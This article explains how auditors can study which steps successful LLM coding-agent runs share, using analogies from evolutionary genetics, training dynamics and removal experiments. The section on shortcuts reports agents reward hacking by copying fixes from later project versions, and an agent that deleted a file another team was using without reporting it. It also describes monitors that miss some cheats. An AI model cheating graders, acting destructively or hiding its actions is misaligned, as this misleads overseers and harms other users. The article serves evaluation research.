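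The raw percentages exaggerate that difference, because agents with very different success rates can't agree often. In SWE-agent, Claude 3 Opus solved 15.1% of the tasks and Claude 4 Sonnet solved 66.6%, so they could have agreed on at most 48.5%. Cohen's kappa corrects for success rates. It is about 0.79 for the two agents with Claude Opus 4.5, which agreed on 93% of tasks, and about 0.43 for the two with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which agreed on 71%. Even unrelated agents would have a kappa above zero, since they would tend to solve the easy tasks and fail the hard ones.

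The same study suggests that a model and its prompt affect different behaviors. SWE-agent's prompt includes an instruction to write a script that reproduces the error, and a given model wrote more of these scripts in SWE-agent than in OpenHands, where it searched more. Total validation was similar, at 18.2 and 20.0 actions per run. The agreement an auditor finds between runs may therefore come from a shared prompt if the label is narrow, such as "reproduction script", or from a shared model if it is broad, such as "validation".

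The study's correlations between habits and success have the same weakness as the correlation in Felsenstein's example of 40 species. Its 19 agents use only 14 models and 8 scaffolds, and 12 of the agents run in either SWE-agent or OpenHands. If we count only the 14 models as independent, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.54 in magnitude to be significant. Late editing (+0.68) and early editing (−0.78) pass this threshold, but validation (+0.50) doesn't. If we count only the 8 scaffolds, the threshold rises to about 0.74, and only early editing passes. These thresholds are rough, since nobody knows how many independent agents the 19 are equivalent to.

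### Hidden and mixed ancestry

Public records don't always show where a model came from. *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) measures the distance between two models from their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The distance is 0 for identical models and about 1.57 for unrelated ones. Ritch checked the listed parents of 101 models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Two models appeared unrelated to their listed parent, and several others were closer to a different model than to their listed parent.

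Comparing weights can't detect distillation, because the student copies the teacher's behaviour rather than its weights. The median weight distance between students and teachers was 1.568, the same as between independently trained models.

An older method, PhyloLM, compares outputs. It treats each prompt as a gene and the first four characters of a model's continuation as a variant of that gene (*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, 2026). In Ritch's tests, PhyloLM placed independently trained models from the same company closer together (0.779) than models from different companies (1.159). It also did not clearly detect distillation. The median distance between student and teacher was 0.987, compared with 0.796 between the teacher and the model the student was made from. These medians come from only seven cases, but an auditor who suspects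 distillation should probably still compare the agents' traces, as Oderinwale did.

Ritch also notes that model lineages are not trees. Developers merge models or combine layers from several of them, which resembles hybridisation between species. A merged model has more than one parent, so Felsenstein's contrasts don't apply directly.

Without a reliable tree, the auditor can group runs by base model, then repeat the analysis, grouping them by scaffold, prompt and teacher. Each grouping corrects for only part of the relatedness. Linguists who group languages by family have the same problem, because this ignores the closer relationships within each family, according to *Computational Typology* (2025).

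### How training can spread useless habits

Reinforcement learning can give a whole lineage a habit that never helped it. A common method for training agents, GRPO, samples a group of runs at the same task and calculates an advantage for each:

advantage = (reward of the run − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

A positive advantage makes the agent's actions in that run more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. *My FAULT* (2026) notes that every step in the run receives the same advantage.

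Lineage A could be such a group, with six successes and two failures. If the reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, each step in a successful run gets an advantage of +0.54, and each step in a failed run gets −1.62. The reproduction script occurs once in each of the eight runs, so its credit adds up to zero. Testing occurs only in the successes, so all its credit is positive.

Any other step that accompanied testing would get the same credit, even if it was useless. Geneticists call this hitchhiking, where a neutral variant becomes common because it sits close to a useful one on the DNA and is inherited with it. All the steps in an agent's run are linked in this way, so training can separate a useless step from a useful one only if they sometimes occur apart.

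A variant can also become common by luck alone, especially in a small population. Geneticists call this drift. Suppose four of the eight runs contain a pointless directory listing. If the listing is unrelated to success, there is a 21% chance that all four are among the six successes, in which case it gets only positive credit. In another group, it may get negative credit instead. The credit averages toward zero over many groups, but it doesn't cancel exactly.

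GRPO also doesn't reliably remove useless steps. When every run in a group succeeds, all the advantages are zero, so an agent that has mastered a task gets no signal to drop the steps it doesn't need. *PORTool* (2025) presents a theorem on how this kind of update can also make a necessary step less likely, since the step is penalized when a run fails for another reason.

Some newer training methods score individual steps. In *Making Every Tool Call Count*, Long, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that runs with the same correct answer can contain useful, redundant and off-target tool calls. They had a teacher model list the evidence each question requires, and penalised calls that didn't seek it or that repeated an earlier search. But the teacher compiled the list from practice runs by the agent being trained, so it could have listed one of the agent's habits as a requirement.

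Some evidence suggests that useless habits do spread. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The company traced this to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality. The reward favoured outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets the company audited. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions.

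During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt, where the reward did not apply. Outputs containing the words also ended up in the training data for GPT-5.5, which had the habit even though OpenAI never launched it with the Nerdy personality. One reward did favour the words directly, so this isn't pure hitchhiking. But it shows that a habit can spread to situations where nothing rewards it, and that reused outputs may then pass it on to a later model.

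*Not Every User Says It All* (2026) reports a possible case of false conservation in the tool calls of agents that make bookings for simulated customers. After GRPO training, about 70% of dialogues contained an exact repeat of an earlier call. These dialogues scored 35 to 38 points, compared with 53 to 61 for the others. The paper suggests that GRPO reinforced the repeats by crediting every turn equally. However, a method that credited individual steps raised the success rate without reducing exact repeats. The paper mentions another possible cause: the agent's context did not record that a call had failed.

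Training can also remove a sensible habit. In the same study, the reward for one set of customer service tasks depended only on the final state of the database. When the customer's "yes" was lost in transmission, the untrained agent asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18%. After training with customers whose replies always arrived, the agent went ahead 78% of the time. An auditor who compared that lineage's successes might conclude that confirmation is unnecessary, although real customers would probably want to be asked.

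### Counting lineages in the invented data

The simplest correction is to weight every lineage equally. This lowers the reproduction script's share among the successes from 6/8, when each run counts equally, to 1/3. R, E, T and U stay at 100%.

The lower figure still doesn't show that the script is useless. The script never varies within a lineage, so we can't separate its effect from everything else that distinguishes A from B and C. To find out whether it matters, the auditor would need runs from lineage A without the script, which a removal test could provide.

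Effective sample size is the number of independent runs that a set of related runs is worth. For *n* runs from one lineage, it is roughly

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between two runs from the lineage. If *ρ* = 0, all the runs count in full, and if *ρ* = 1, they count as one. With *ρ* = 0.5, six runs are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and 300 runs are worth about 2.0. However many runs the auditor adds, the effective number never exceeds 1/*ρ*.

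Shared ancestry weakens any claim that a step is necessary. If the runs in each lineage are fully correlated, the eight invented successes count as only three independent ones. Up to 63% of all successes could then lack a step found in all eight, compared with 31% if the runs were independent.

To check whether a step is linked to success, the auditor can shuffle the outcomes within each lineage. In lineage A, there are 28 ways to choose which two of the eight runs failed, and only one of them picks the two runs without a test. In lineage B, one of the two possible arrangements matches the data. Both runs in lineage C contain a test, so shuffling their outcomes changes nothing. The p-value for the test step is therefore 1/28 × 1/2 = 1/56, or 0.018.

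That nearly matches the result of Fisher's exact test, which ignored lineages. Shuffling within lineages prevents differences between lineages from looking like an effect of the step, but it still treats the eight runs from lineage A as separate evidence. This is appropriate if the auditor only wants to know about these particular agents.

If the auditor wants to know whether testing helps agents in general, each lineage should count once. The results from lineages A and B favour testing, and those from C show no difference. If testing had no effect, the results from two lineages would both favour it by chance a quarter of the time. Even if the results from every lineage favoured testing, it would take seven lineages to reach significance after correcting for six labels.

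The same correction can make a large difference with real data. Ritch tested how often PhyloLM placed a parent model between two of its descendants, and found that it did so in 66.7% of 450 cases. If the cases were independent, the 95% interval would be about 62% to 71%. Ritch instead resampled whole lineages, which gave an interval of 26.6% to 74.9%. About 15 independent cases would give an interval that wide.

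The auditor can also leave out one lineage at a time and repeat the search. In the invented data, R, E, T and U remain in every success whichever lineage is left out. Without lineage A, the script disappears, which shows that only that lineage used it. But searching (S) then looks conserved, because both of the remaining successes contain it. Leaving out a large lineage removes its influence but leaves very few runs to compare.

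When there is money for more runs, runs from new lineages are usually more useful than repeats, as long as the lineages are not too different. *Statistical power of phylo-HMM for evolutionarily conserved element detection* simulated the kind of model that phastCons uses and found that longer branches improved detection up to a point, then made it worse. Runs from agents with an entirely different strategy can also be hard to align with the rest.

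### The missing neutral rate

These corrections reduce the influence of large lineages, but the auditor can't use them to estimate how often separate lineages would contain the same useless step. For DNA, biologists can estimate this from the neutral rate. Agents have no agreed equivalent, although there are a few candidates.

One baseline is an agent trained with random rewards, which imitates evolution without selection. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) counted how often a Qwen model used code in its answers before and after training. Correct rewards made code less common, while random rewards had no significant effect. Compared with this baseline, training with correct rewards selected against the use of code.

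However, random rewards can have surprisingly large effects. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes an experiment in which random rewards raised another Qwen model's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards. Proposed explanations are that GRPO's limit on the size of each update amplifies the model's existing habits, that the model had seen the test questions before, or that stronger models are less easily harmed by random rewards.

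If the first explanation is right, a common habit can spread without being useful. A neutral baseline should include that effect, but it would depend on the training method and the model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two versions of an OLMo-2 model, from different stages of its training, on identical responses with identical random rewards, and the results still differed.

Another candidate is the distance between models' weights. Biologists use the steady build-up of neutral mutations as a molecular clock, and Ritch found something similar in Pythia, a set of models with published intermediate versions. An intermediate version's squared distance from the final model closely followed the amount of training remaining, measured by the sum of the learning rates (*R*² = 0.98).

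This clock doesn't measure habits. Two Pythia models that started with the same weights and trained on almost the same text ended up 1.55 apart, which made them look nearly unrelated, but they could still have learned many of the same habits from that text. Behaviour may not change at a constant speed either. *LLM DNA* (2025) built a family tree from models' responses, and its branch lengths suggest that the Qwen and Gemma families change faster than the Llama series.

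A third option is to look at choices that can't affect the outcome, as biologists do with DNA letters that don't alter the protein. For a coding agent, these might include the name of a temporary script or the order in which it reads two files. Suppose an auditor lists 20 such choices and finds that all the successful lineages agree on 12. A useless habit then has about a 60% chance of looking conserved, which corresponds to *b* = 0.5 in the formula for DNA. If the lineages agree on only one of the 20, the chance is 5%, and a shared step is much stronger evidence.

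It is hard to choose baseline examples that vary as readily as the step being tested. Agents may pick a new file name in every run but write a reproduction script every time, even if neither affects success. A baseline made from file names would then set the expected level of conservation too low, and the script would look more important than it is.

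## Removing a shared step to see whether success falls

An auditor has no neutral rate to compare against, but can instead remove a shared step and see whether success falls. Biologists have done the equivalent by deleting some of the most strongly conserved DNA they know, and their first results were misleading.

### Deleting perfectly conserved DNA

The human genome contains 481 stretches of at least 200 letters that are identical in humans, mice and rats, whose last common ancestor lived about 80 million years ago. Biologists call them ultraconserved elements. Many are enhancers, which switch on a nearby gene in particular tissues of the embryo. Even if each letter had a 50% chance of staying the same without selection, a stretch of 200 would stay identical only about once in 10⁶⁰ cases.

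Ahituv, Zhu and colleagues (2007), in *Deletion of Ultraconserved Elements Yields Viable Mice*, deleted four ultraconserved elements, each in a separate line of mice. To improve their chances of seeing an effect, they chose enhancers close to genes whose loss causes marked defects. All four lines were viable and fertile, and the mice differed at most slightly from normal littermates in growth, survival to 25 weeks and 16 blood tests. The result surprised the genomicist Diane Dickel, who is quoted as saying "those mice should have been dead" in Scientific American's *"Dark Matter" DNA Influences Brain Development*.

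The tests could have missed a lot. Pathologists examined only four mice from each line. In one line, 2 of 102 mice had a single kidney, compared with none of 30 normal littermates. But if normal mice had the same 2% rate, a group of 30 would have no cases about 55% of the time, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the deletion was responsible.

Dickel, Ypsilanti and colleagues (2018), in *Ultraconserved Enhancers Are Required for Normal Development*, looked more closely at mice that lacked one or two of the ultraconserved enhancers near *Arx*, a gene essential for brain development. These mice were also viable and fertile, but nearly all the lines had neurological or growth abnormalities. Elnitski and Ovcharenko (2018), in *The hypothesis of ultraconserved enhancer dispensability overturned*, report that body mass was up to 15% lower and one type of neuron was reduced by 62%. By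 contrast, male mice without *Arx* itself die within two days of birth.

*Perfect and imperfect views of ultraconserved sequences* (Snetkova, Pennacchio and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers had deleted eight ultraconserved enhancers one at a time and found defects in four of the lines. Snetkova and colleagues think such defects would probably be harmful in the wild, but no published experiment had tested this at the time.

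An enhancer can also be important even if not every letter in it is. *Ultraconserved enhancer function does not require perfect sequence conservation* (Snetkova, Ypsilanti and colleagues, 2021) tested 74 altered versions of 23 ultraconserved enhancers, with 2%, 5% or 20% of the ultraconserved letters changed. The researchers checked in mouse embryos whether each version still switched on a marker gene in the right tissues, and the people scoring the embryos did not know which version they were looking at. For 19 of the 23 enhancers, at least one altered version worked normally. That is a lenient standard, but ten enhancers still had a normally working version with 5% of the letters changed. Of nine such versions tested again three days later in development, five showed no loss of activity.

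These results fit the warning from Kellis and colleagues that a deletion can look harmless because its effect is subtle, depends on the conditions, or is masked by another element. Removing a step from an agent's run can look harmless for similar reasons. An auditor who records only whether the grader's tests pass can miss ways the code got worse that those tests don't cover. A step may also matter only on hard tasks, or only when the agent's usual method fails. Even if removing a step does reduce success, its exact form may be unimportant. For example, an agent may need to test its work without needing one particular test command.

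### Four kinds of experiment

| Experiment | What it estimates | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent not to take the step | The effect of the instruction across all runs | Agents may ignore the instruction, or it may distract them |
| Remove the tool | The value of everything the agent does with the tool | The agent may find a substitute, or waste time on failed calls |
| Delete the step and replay from a saved state | The effect of the step at that point in that run | Later parts of the run may depend on a result that no longer exists |
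| Insert the step into runs that lack it | The benefit to runs that would have gone without it | The agent may take the step and ignore the result |

Instructions tend to understate the effect of a step because some agents don't follow them. If an instruction changes behaviour in a share *c* of runs, and affects success in no other way, then

observed difference = *c* × average effect in the runs that changed

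With *c* = 0.4, a real fall of 10 points shows up as a fall of 4.

An instruction that bans a step can also affect success for reasons unrelated to the step. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt a set of desktop computer tasks three times each. When two of the three attempts used screens with cosmetic changes, Claude Sonnet 4.6's average success rate fell from 70.2% to 67.5%, and the share of tasks it solved all three times from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's drop was smaller and not significant, and Kimi 2.5's results hardly changed. An auditor who bans a step should therefore give the control group a similar instruction that ought to make no difference, such as a ban on a command the task never requires.

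Removal and insertion can give different results even when both work as intended, because removal measures how much a step helps the runs that would normally contain it, while insertion measures how much it would help the runs that normally wouldn't. For example, if agents test mainly when they are unsure of a fix, testing may help more in the runs that already contain it.

Replaying from a saved state gives the auditor the most control over what changes:

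1. Save the files, the running programs and the agent's conversation just before the step.
2. Make several copies of this state. Let the agent take the step in half of them, and block it in the other half.
3. Let the agent finish every copy, choosing its own actions.
4. Compare the success rates of the two halves with each other, not with the original run.

The original run is a poor comparison because the auditor chose it for its success, and the agent might fail on a second try even with every step allowed. In the study by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, an agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% in all ten. On about 42% of tasks, then, its results varied between attempts although nothing had changed. One failed replay is therefore weak evidence that the deleted step mattered.

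Trying to remove the randomness doesn't solve this, because it also changes the agent's success rate. With temperature 0 and other measures to make output repeatable, one model's average success rate fell from 32.9% to 29.3%, and another's rose from 22.6% to 25.9%. Repeated attempts still gave different results, even when the agent also had to follow the same written plan each time.

Lee's proposal to steer copied runs back towards the usual tools is an insertion test of this kind.

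### Removing the test from the invented runs

Testing (T) separated the invented successes from the failures better than any other event. But running tests doesn't change the code, so a test can help only if its result leads to another edit. In seven of the eight successes, the agent submitted straight after its only test. If the auditor deleted that test and the agent submitted anyway, the code and the grade would be the same.

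The exception is A6 (RPETETU), where the first test failed and the agent edited the file again. Without that test, it might have submitted the broken code. If the agents otherwise behaved the same, a ban on testing would therefore eliminate at most one of the eight successes. But an agent that knows it can't test may read the code more carefully, and the experiment would then measure the value of testing minus the value of the extra care.

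A6 also shows why the agent has to choose its own actions after the deleted step. If the auditor deleted the first test but replayed the later actions as recorded, the second edit would still fix the bug, and testing would seem to have no effect even though A6 is the one run where it may have made the difference.

Inserting a test could have a larger effect in this data set. A7, A8 and B2 submitted without testing, and a forced test might have exposed their mistakes in time to correct them. Anywhere from none to all three would then have succeeded. Testing doesn't guarantee success, because C2 ran a test and still failed.

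### Coding agents with and without tests

*To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on real tasks. The researchers gave three coding agents the same 200 tasks from two versions of SWE-bench, under five conditions that ranged from no code execution to unlimited execution. In the strictest condition, the prompt told the agents not to run tests or project scripts. The researchers also left out each project's dependencies, so any attempt to run its code failed, though short, general Python commands still worked.

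The ban made little difference. Claude Code solved 63% of tasks under the ban and 64% without restrictions. For Claude Code and Codex together, the gap was 1.25 points, or 5 of 400 attempts, which was not significant. The third agent, OpenCode with an older open model, solved 10% either way.

Because every agent attempted the same tasks in each condition, Lin and colleagues could use McNemar's test, which considers only the tasks where the outcomes differ:

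χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

Here *b* is the number of tasks solved only in one condition, and *c* the number solved only in the other. Suppose that only the unrestricted run succeeded in 23 of the 400 pairs, and only the run under the ban succeeded in 18. Then χ² = 0.61 and p = 0.43, and the 95% interval for the effect of running code on the success rate goes from a 4.4-point increase to a 1.9-point decrease. These results would rule out a large average benefit but not a small one.

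The traces suggest why the benefit was small. The two commercial agents finished 54% to 66% of cases with a single edit, as in most of the invented successes. When they failed, their code passed their own checks in 81% to 100% of cases, so testing gave them no reason to try again. By contrast, only 11% of OpenCode's failed cases passed its own checks, so it usually had evidence that something was wrong but couldn't fix it.

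Reproducing a bug was rarely necessary for finding the right file, at least on these tasks. Claude Code ran code to reproduce the bug in 55% of its successful cases, but the commercial agents found the right file more than 95% of the time even when they couldn't run the project.

Commercial models may have seen the fixes during training, which would make testing less useful. Lin and colleagues included OpenCode partly to rule this out, because its model's training data ended before the release of SWE-bench Verified. But developers had already resolved the benchmark's GitHub issues by then, so the model could still have seen the fixes. A 10% success rate also leaves little room for a fall. And the researchers used the first 100 tasks in each benchmark's standard order, which may not represent the rest.

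Chen and colleagues tested a narrower habit, writing new test files. For four of their models, they reran all 500 tasks with a prompt that encouraged or discouraged this habit. Depending on the model, the agents started or stopped writing test files as requested on 36.8% to 93.2% of tasks. The number of tasks solved differed by 0 to 13, and none of the differences was significant.

Incomplete compliance could hide a larger effect. If a difference of 13 tasks (2.6 percentage points) came from the model with 36.8% compliance, the average effect on the tasks where behaviour changed would be about 7 points. The original runs also came from a public leaderboard, and three of the four models had used slightly older versions of the scaffold. Agents that wrote no new test files could still run the project's existing tests, so this experiment is weaker evidence about testing in general than the experiment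 that banned running code.

Neither study supports the idea that most of these tasks require testing. Running code also uses more tokens, the small pieces of text that providers count to measure and charge for a model's work. Claude Code used 56% to 62% fewer tokens under the ban. OpenCode did best when allowed a single test run, perhaps because the output of repeated runs took up too much of its limited context.

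### The Governor trial

*Your Agent Has a Genome* also reports a trial of Governor, the program that issues the reminders to verify. Governor adds a warning to the agent's instructions when it detects one of several patterns, such as three executions in a row without verification. Deng switched it on halfway through the eight days of data collection.

| | Runs | Failures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
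| Before Governor | 101 | 12 | 88.1% |
| After Governor | 246 | 14 | 94.3% |

This is weaker evidence than the controlled studies because runs were not assigned to the two groups at random. The tasks came from everyday use and may have been easier in the second period. The user may also have learned to give better instructions. Deng kept the system prompt unchanged, which rules out a prompt change as the explanation, but acknowledges the other possibilities and recommends a randomised trial. Even if the groups were comparable, the 6.2-point rise would be of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.047, or 0.078 with Yates's correction).

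After the switch, runs that received a warning succeeded 96.4% of the time, compared with 86.8% for runs that did not. This doesn't show that the warnings helped, because the most common warning requires 12 exploration steps in a row, so a run that fails early never receives it. In Deng's data, runs of more than 15 steps succeeded 97.4% of the time, while runs without a warning averaged 5.6 steps.

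The paper also reports that Governor shortened runs from an average of 22.2 steps to 14.0. Those figures imply an overall average of 16.4 steps, but the paper gives 8.7 for the same 347 runs, so the size of any reduction is uncertain.

Because several rules were active at once, even a convincing rise in success would not show which one had helped. A better trial would test one rule at a time. Whenever a run met the rule's condition, the program would randomly send or withhold the warning. The runs with and without the warning would then all have reached the same point.

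### How many runs a removal test needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from *p*₁ to *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

| Fall in success rate | Runs per group |
|---|---|
| 80% to 70% | 290 |
| 80% to 75% | 1,090 |
| 80% to 79% | 25,600 |

Pairing the runs by task can reduce the number of runs needed. If the two conditions give different outcomes on only 20% of tasks, about 155 pairs are enough to detect the 10-point fall. However, the formula is for independent runs, so ten attempts at each of 29 tasks provide less information than 290 attempts at different tasks.

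Testing whether a step is necessary takes far fewer runs, because removing a necessary step reduces the success rate to zero. If an agent normally succeeds 80% of the time, three attempts would all fail by chance only 0.8% of the time. One success without the step would show that it is unnecessary, as long as the grader was right and the agent did not take the step in some unrecorded way.

### Steps that can replace each other

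Removing one step at a time can miss two steps that do the same job. Take the two ways of locating a fault: searching the code works with probability *a*, and reading an error message works with probability *b*. If the two are independent, the agent locates the fault with probability

1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

With *a* = *b* = 0.9, the success rate is 99%. Removing both methods lowers it to zero, but removing only one lowers it to 90%, so neither seems to matter much when tested alone.

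Osterwalder, Barozzi and colleagues (2018), in *Enhancer redundancy provides phenotypic robustness in mammalian development*, found this pattern in mouse limbs. They deleted ten conserved enhancers one at a time, and none of the deletions visibly changed the limb skeleton. They then deleted three pairs of enhancers. The two enhancers in each pair were active in overlapping parts of the limb and probably controlled the same gene. Two of the three paired deletions caused defects, extra digits in one case and underdeveloped thigh bones in the other.

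Single deletions also caused defects when the mice had only one working copy of the gene the enhancer controlled. An auditor could similarly repeat a removal test with a weaker model or a stricter limit on steps, so that the agent has less room to compensate. A drop in success would show that the step can matter, but not how much it matters under normal conditions.

Similar steps can't always substitute for each other. Researchers deleted two pairs of enhancers near *Arx*. Losing one pair generally had more severe effects than losing either of its enhancers alone, while losing the other pair was about as severe as losing just one of its enhancers, according to a 2022 review by Snetkova and colleagues.

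Even with six labels, testing every pair would take 4,350 runs (15 pairs at 290 runs each), plus a control group. The auditor can narrow the choice by checking what agents do when one step is blocked. If they read error messages more often when searching is banned, then searching and reading error messages are good candidates for joint removal.

The auditor can also use the successful runs to pick steps to ban together. In the invented data, A3 and A6 succeeded without searching (S), and B1 and C1 succeeded without a reproduction script (P), but no run succeeded without both. This could easily be a coincidence. If the two runs without S and the two without P were each picked at random from the eight, there would be a 54% chance that no run lacked both. To find out whether agents need at least one of the two, the auditor would have to ban both in the same runs.

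## Auditing language model agents

Auditors can use the steps that successful runs share to check that an agent passed by doing the task, to notice when a new version works differently from the old one, and to choose which runs to read. Reading is slow, so a good place to start is with exceptions, such as a successful run that lacks a step found in nearly all the others. These uses assume that the grader is right. If agents can pass without doing the task, the step that passing runs share may be a trick that gets a pass from the grader.

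### Shortcuts as conserved steps

An agent cheats when it satisfies the grader without doing the task as intended, which researchers also call reward hacking. The US standards agency NIST describes one form, solution contamination, in which an agent uses information it would not have in the real setting the test imitates. For example, a coding agent might copy the fix from a later version of the project. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared build cache. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

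Conservation scores can't be used to distinguish such a shortcut from a useful step, because both are common in successful runs and rarer in others. How much this matters depends on how often agents cheat. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, the scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. The rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs.

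Cheating is usually more common among successes than among all runs. If a share *c* of runs cheat and all of these pass, while honest runs pass with probability *p*, the share of successes that cheated is

*c* / (*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*)

| Share of runs that cheat | Share of successes, if honest runs pass 50% of the time | If honest runs pass 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| 8.0% | 14.8% | 30.3% |
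| 62.8% | 77.1% | 89.4% |

These figures are a worst case for each cheating rate, since some cheats fail. Agents may also cheat more or less on other tasks than on Gray Swan's. But the problem can be far worse on some tasks than on average. An agent that always cheated in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would also have a rate of 8.0%. An auditor who aligned its successes in either of those two scenarios would find the shortcut in every run.

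Suppose an agent attempts the same repair 100 times. In 60 runs it copies the fix from a later version of the project, and all of these runs pass. In the other 40 it writes its own fix, and half of these pass.

| Step | 60 copied passes | 20 honest passes | 20 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked up the later version | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Ran tests | 6 | 18 | 10 |

The lookup occurs in 75% of successes and no failures, so it looks like the most useful step in the data. Testing occurs in 30% of successes and 50% of failures, so it looks harmful. Among the honest runs, which don't use the lookup, testing occurs in 90% of successes and 50% of failures. Including the runs that took the shortcut therefore reverses the apparent effect of testing.

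A removal test would not expose the shortcut either. If the auditor blocked the lookup and the agent then always worked honestly, its pass rate would fall from 80% to 50%. A drop that large would count as strong evidence that a step is useful. The auditor therefore has to check what counted as success before looking for shared steps.

Automatic monitors help with this but miss some cases. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to read each run's full reasoning and actions and flag any cheating. AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. NIST had people confirm every successful cheat its tool detected, which removes false alarms but doesn't find cheats the tool missed. If a monitor caught 80% of the copied passes in the example, 12 of the 32 passes that still appeared honest, or 38%, would be copied.

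### AgentLens and lucky passes

An agent can also pass without cheating but in a way that gives little confidence in the result. Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, call this a Lucky Pass. They collected 2,614 runs by eight models in the OpenHands scaffold on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. On 47 of the tasks there were at least five passing runs, and these tasks supplied 1,136 passes to grade. The method has four steps:

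1. Label every step as exploration, implementation, verification or orchestration, which covers planning and bookkeeping.
2. Merge several other passing runs at the same task into a branching diagram, called a prefix tree acceptor. Runs share a path for as long as their steps are equivalent, and branch where they differ.
3. Compare the run with this diagram and give it a score from 0 to 100.
4. Call a pass Ideal if it scores at least 70, Solid from 47 up to 70, and Lucky below 47.

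With each measure on a scale from 0 to 1, the score is

*q* = 25 × coverage + 25 × coherence + 18 × stages + 12 × order + 10 × alignment + 10 × outcome

Coverage is the share of steps on the best-matching path that the run also contains. Coherence rewards moving forward from exploration to implementation to verification, and penalises backtracking and blind retries. The next two measures compare the kinds of step in the run, and their order, with those in the reference. Alignment compares the individual steps. The outcome term gives every passing run 10 points.

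By this score, 20.2% of passes were Ideal, 69.1% Solid and 10.7% Lucky. The last figure depends on the cut-off, which Sahoo and colleagues chose on a separate set of runs using a different formula. They sorted the 122 Lucky Passes into five kinds:

| Kind | Passes | Average steps | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | 3.2 | The agent made a quick fix and checked nothing |
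| Brute force | 42 | 35.6 | Retries and loops continued until something worked |
| Incomplete implementation | 41 | 12.1 | A partial fix passed, apparently because the tests had gaps |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | 50.4 | The agent searched at length without focus |
| Divergent but valid | 15 | 15.5 | The agent found a sound solution unlike the others |

The 15 divergent passes scored low because 65 of the 100 points depend on resemblance to other passing runs, so the score largely measures conservation. These passes were not lucky in the ordinary sense, and without them the overall rate falls to 9.4%.

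This also means AgentLens can't reliably detect cheating. If most passes at a task used the same shortcut, the shortcut would be part of the reference, and using it would earn points. The researchers rebuilt their references without Lucky Passes, which raised the Lucky rate only from 8.3% to 9.2%. But passes that used a common shortcut would probably not have been labeled Lucky, so this check would have left the shortcut in the reference.

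A Lucky Pass isn't necessarily a bad repair either. Runs score higher when they verify their work, but in the experiment by Lin and colleagues, preventing agents from running project code hardly changed how many tasks they solved.

The score does bring out differences that pass rates hide:

| Model | Pass rate | Rank by pass rate | Rank by quality of passes | Lucky share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
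| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.9% | 1 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 2 | 1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 3 | 6 | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 64.6% | 4 | 7 | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.9% | 5 | 8 | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 45.9% | 6 | 5 | 15.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% | 7 | 4 | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 34.9% | 8 | 3 | 4.1% |

Every model changes rank, and GPT-4o rises five places. The quality ranking is the same on the 22 tasks that all eight models solved at least once, so GPT-4o did not rise because it solved only easy tasks. Shared ancestry had some effect on scores. When the references excluded all runs by the tested model, seven of the eight models scored lower, by up to 3.8 points, but the ranking changed little.

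The two Opus versions show the kind of drift an auditor might look for. Opus 4.5 had one Lucky Pass in 196, and Opus 4.6 had 35 in 187. Of those 35, 17 were minimal and unverified, so the newer version seems more likely to submit a quick fix without checking it. The pass rate also fell, but these data don't show that the missing checks caused the drop. Ten tasks accounted for 63% of Lucky Passes, so the 35 are weaker evidence than 35 independent cases.

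One task, fixing a bug in the Python library Requests, shows why exceptions to a pattern are worth reading. GPT-5.3-Codex passed it in six steps, in which it listed and read files, wrote a script to reproduce the bug, and stopped without editing the source code. A passing run by GPT-4.1 also contained no edit. Sahoo and colleagues attribute passes like the first to gaps in the tests, but a test for a bug should fail if the bug is still there. The tests may not have worked properly, the traces may be incomplete, or someone may have recorded the outcomes wrongly. An auditor who trusted the outcomes would conclude that fixing this bug doesn't require an edit.

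### Tools that look beyond the labels

Steps with the same label can differ in important ways. For example, one edit may repair the faulty line, while another changes the test that would have exposed the fault. Three tools either keep more of this detail than a sequence of labels does or let the auditor ask more precise questions about it.

ProcGrep, which Oderinwale released with the study of agents' habits, searches traces for patterns that the auditor specifies. For example, an auditor can look for runs in which the agent searched the code, read at least three files within the first eight steps, made an edit, and submitted without testing. Unlike a motif finder, ProcGrep can also search for the absence of a step.

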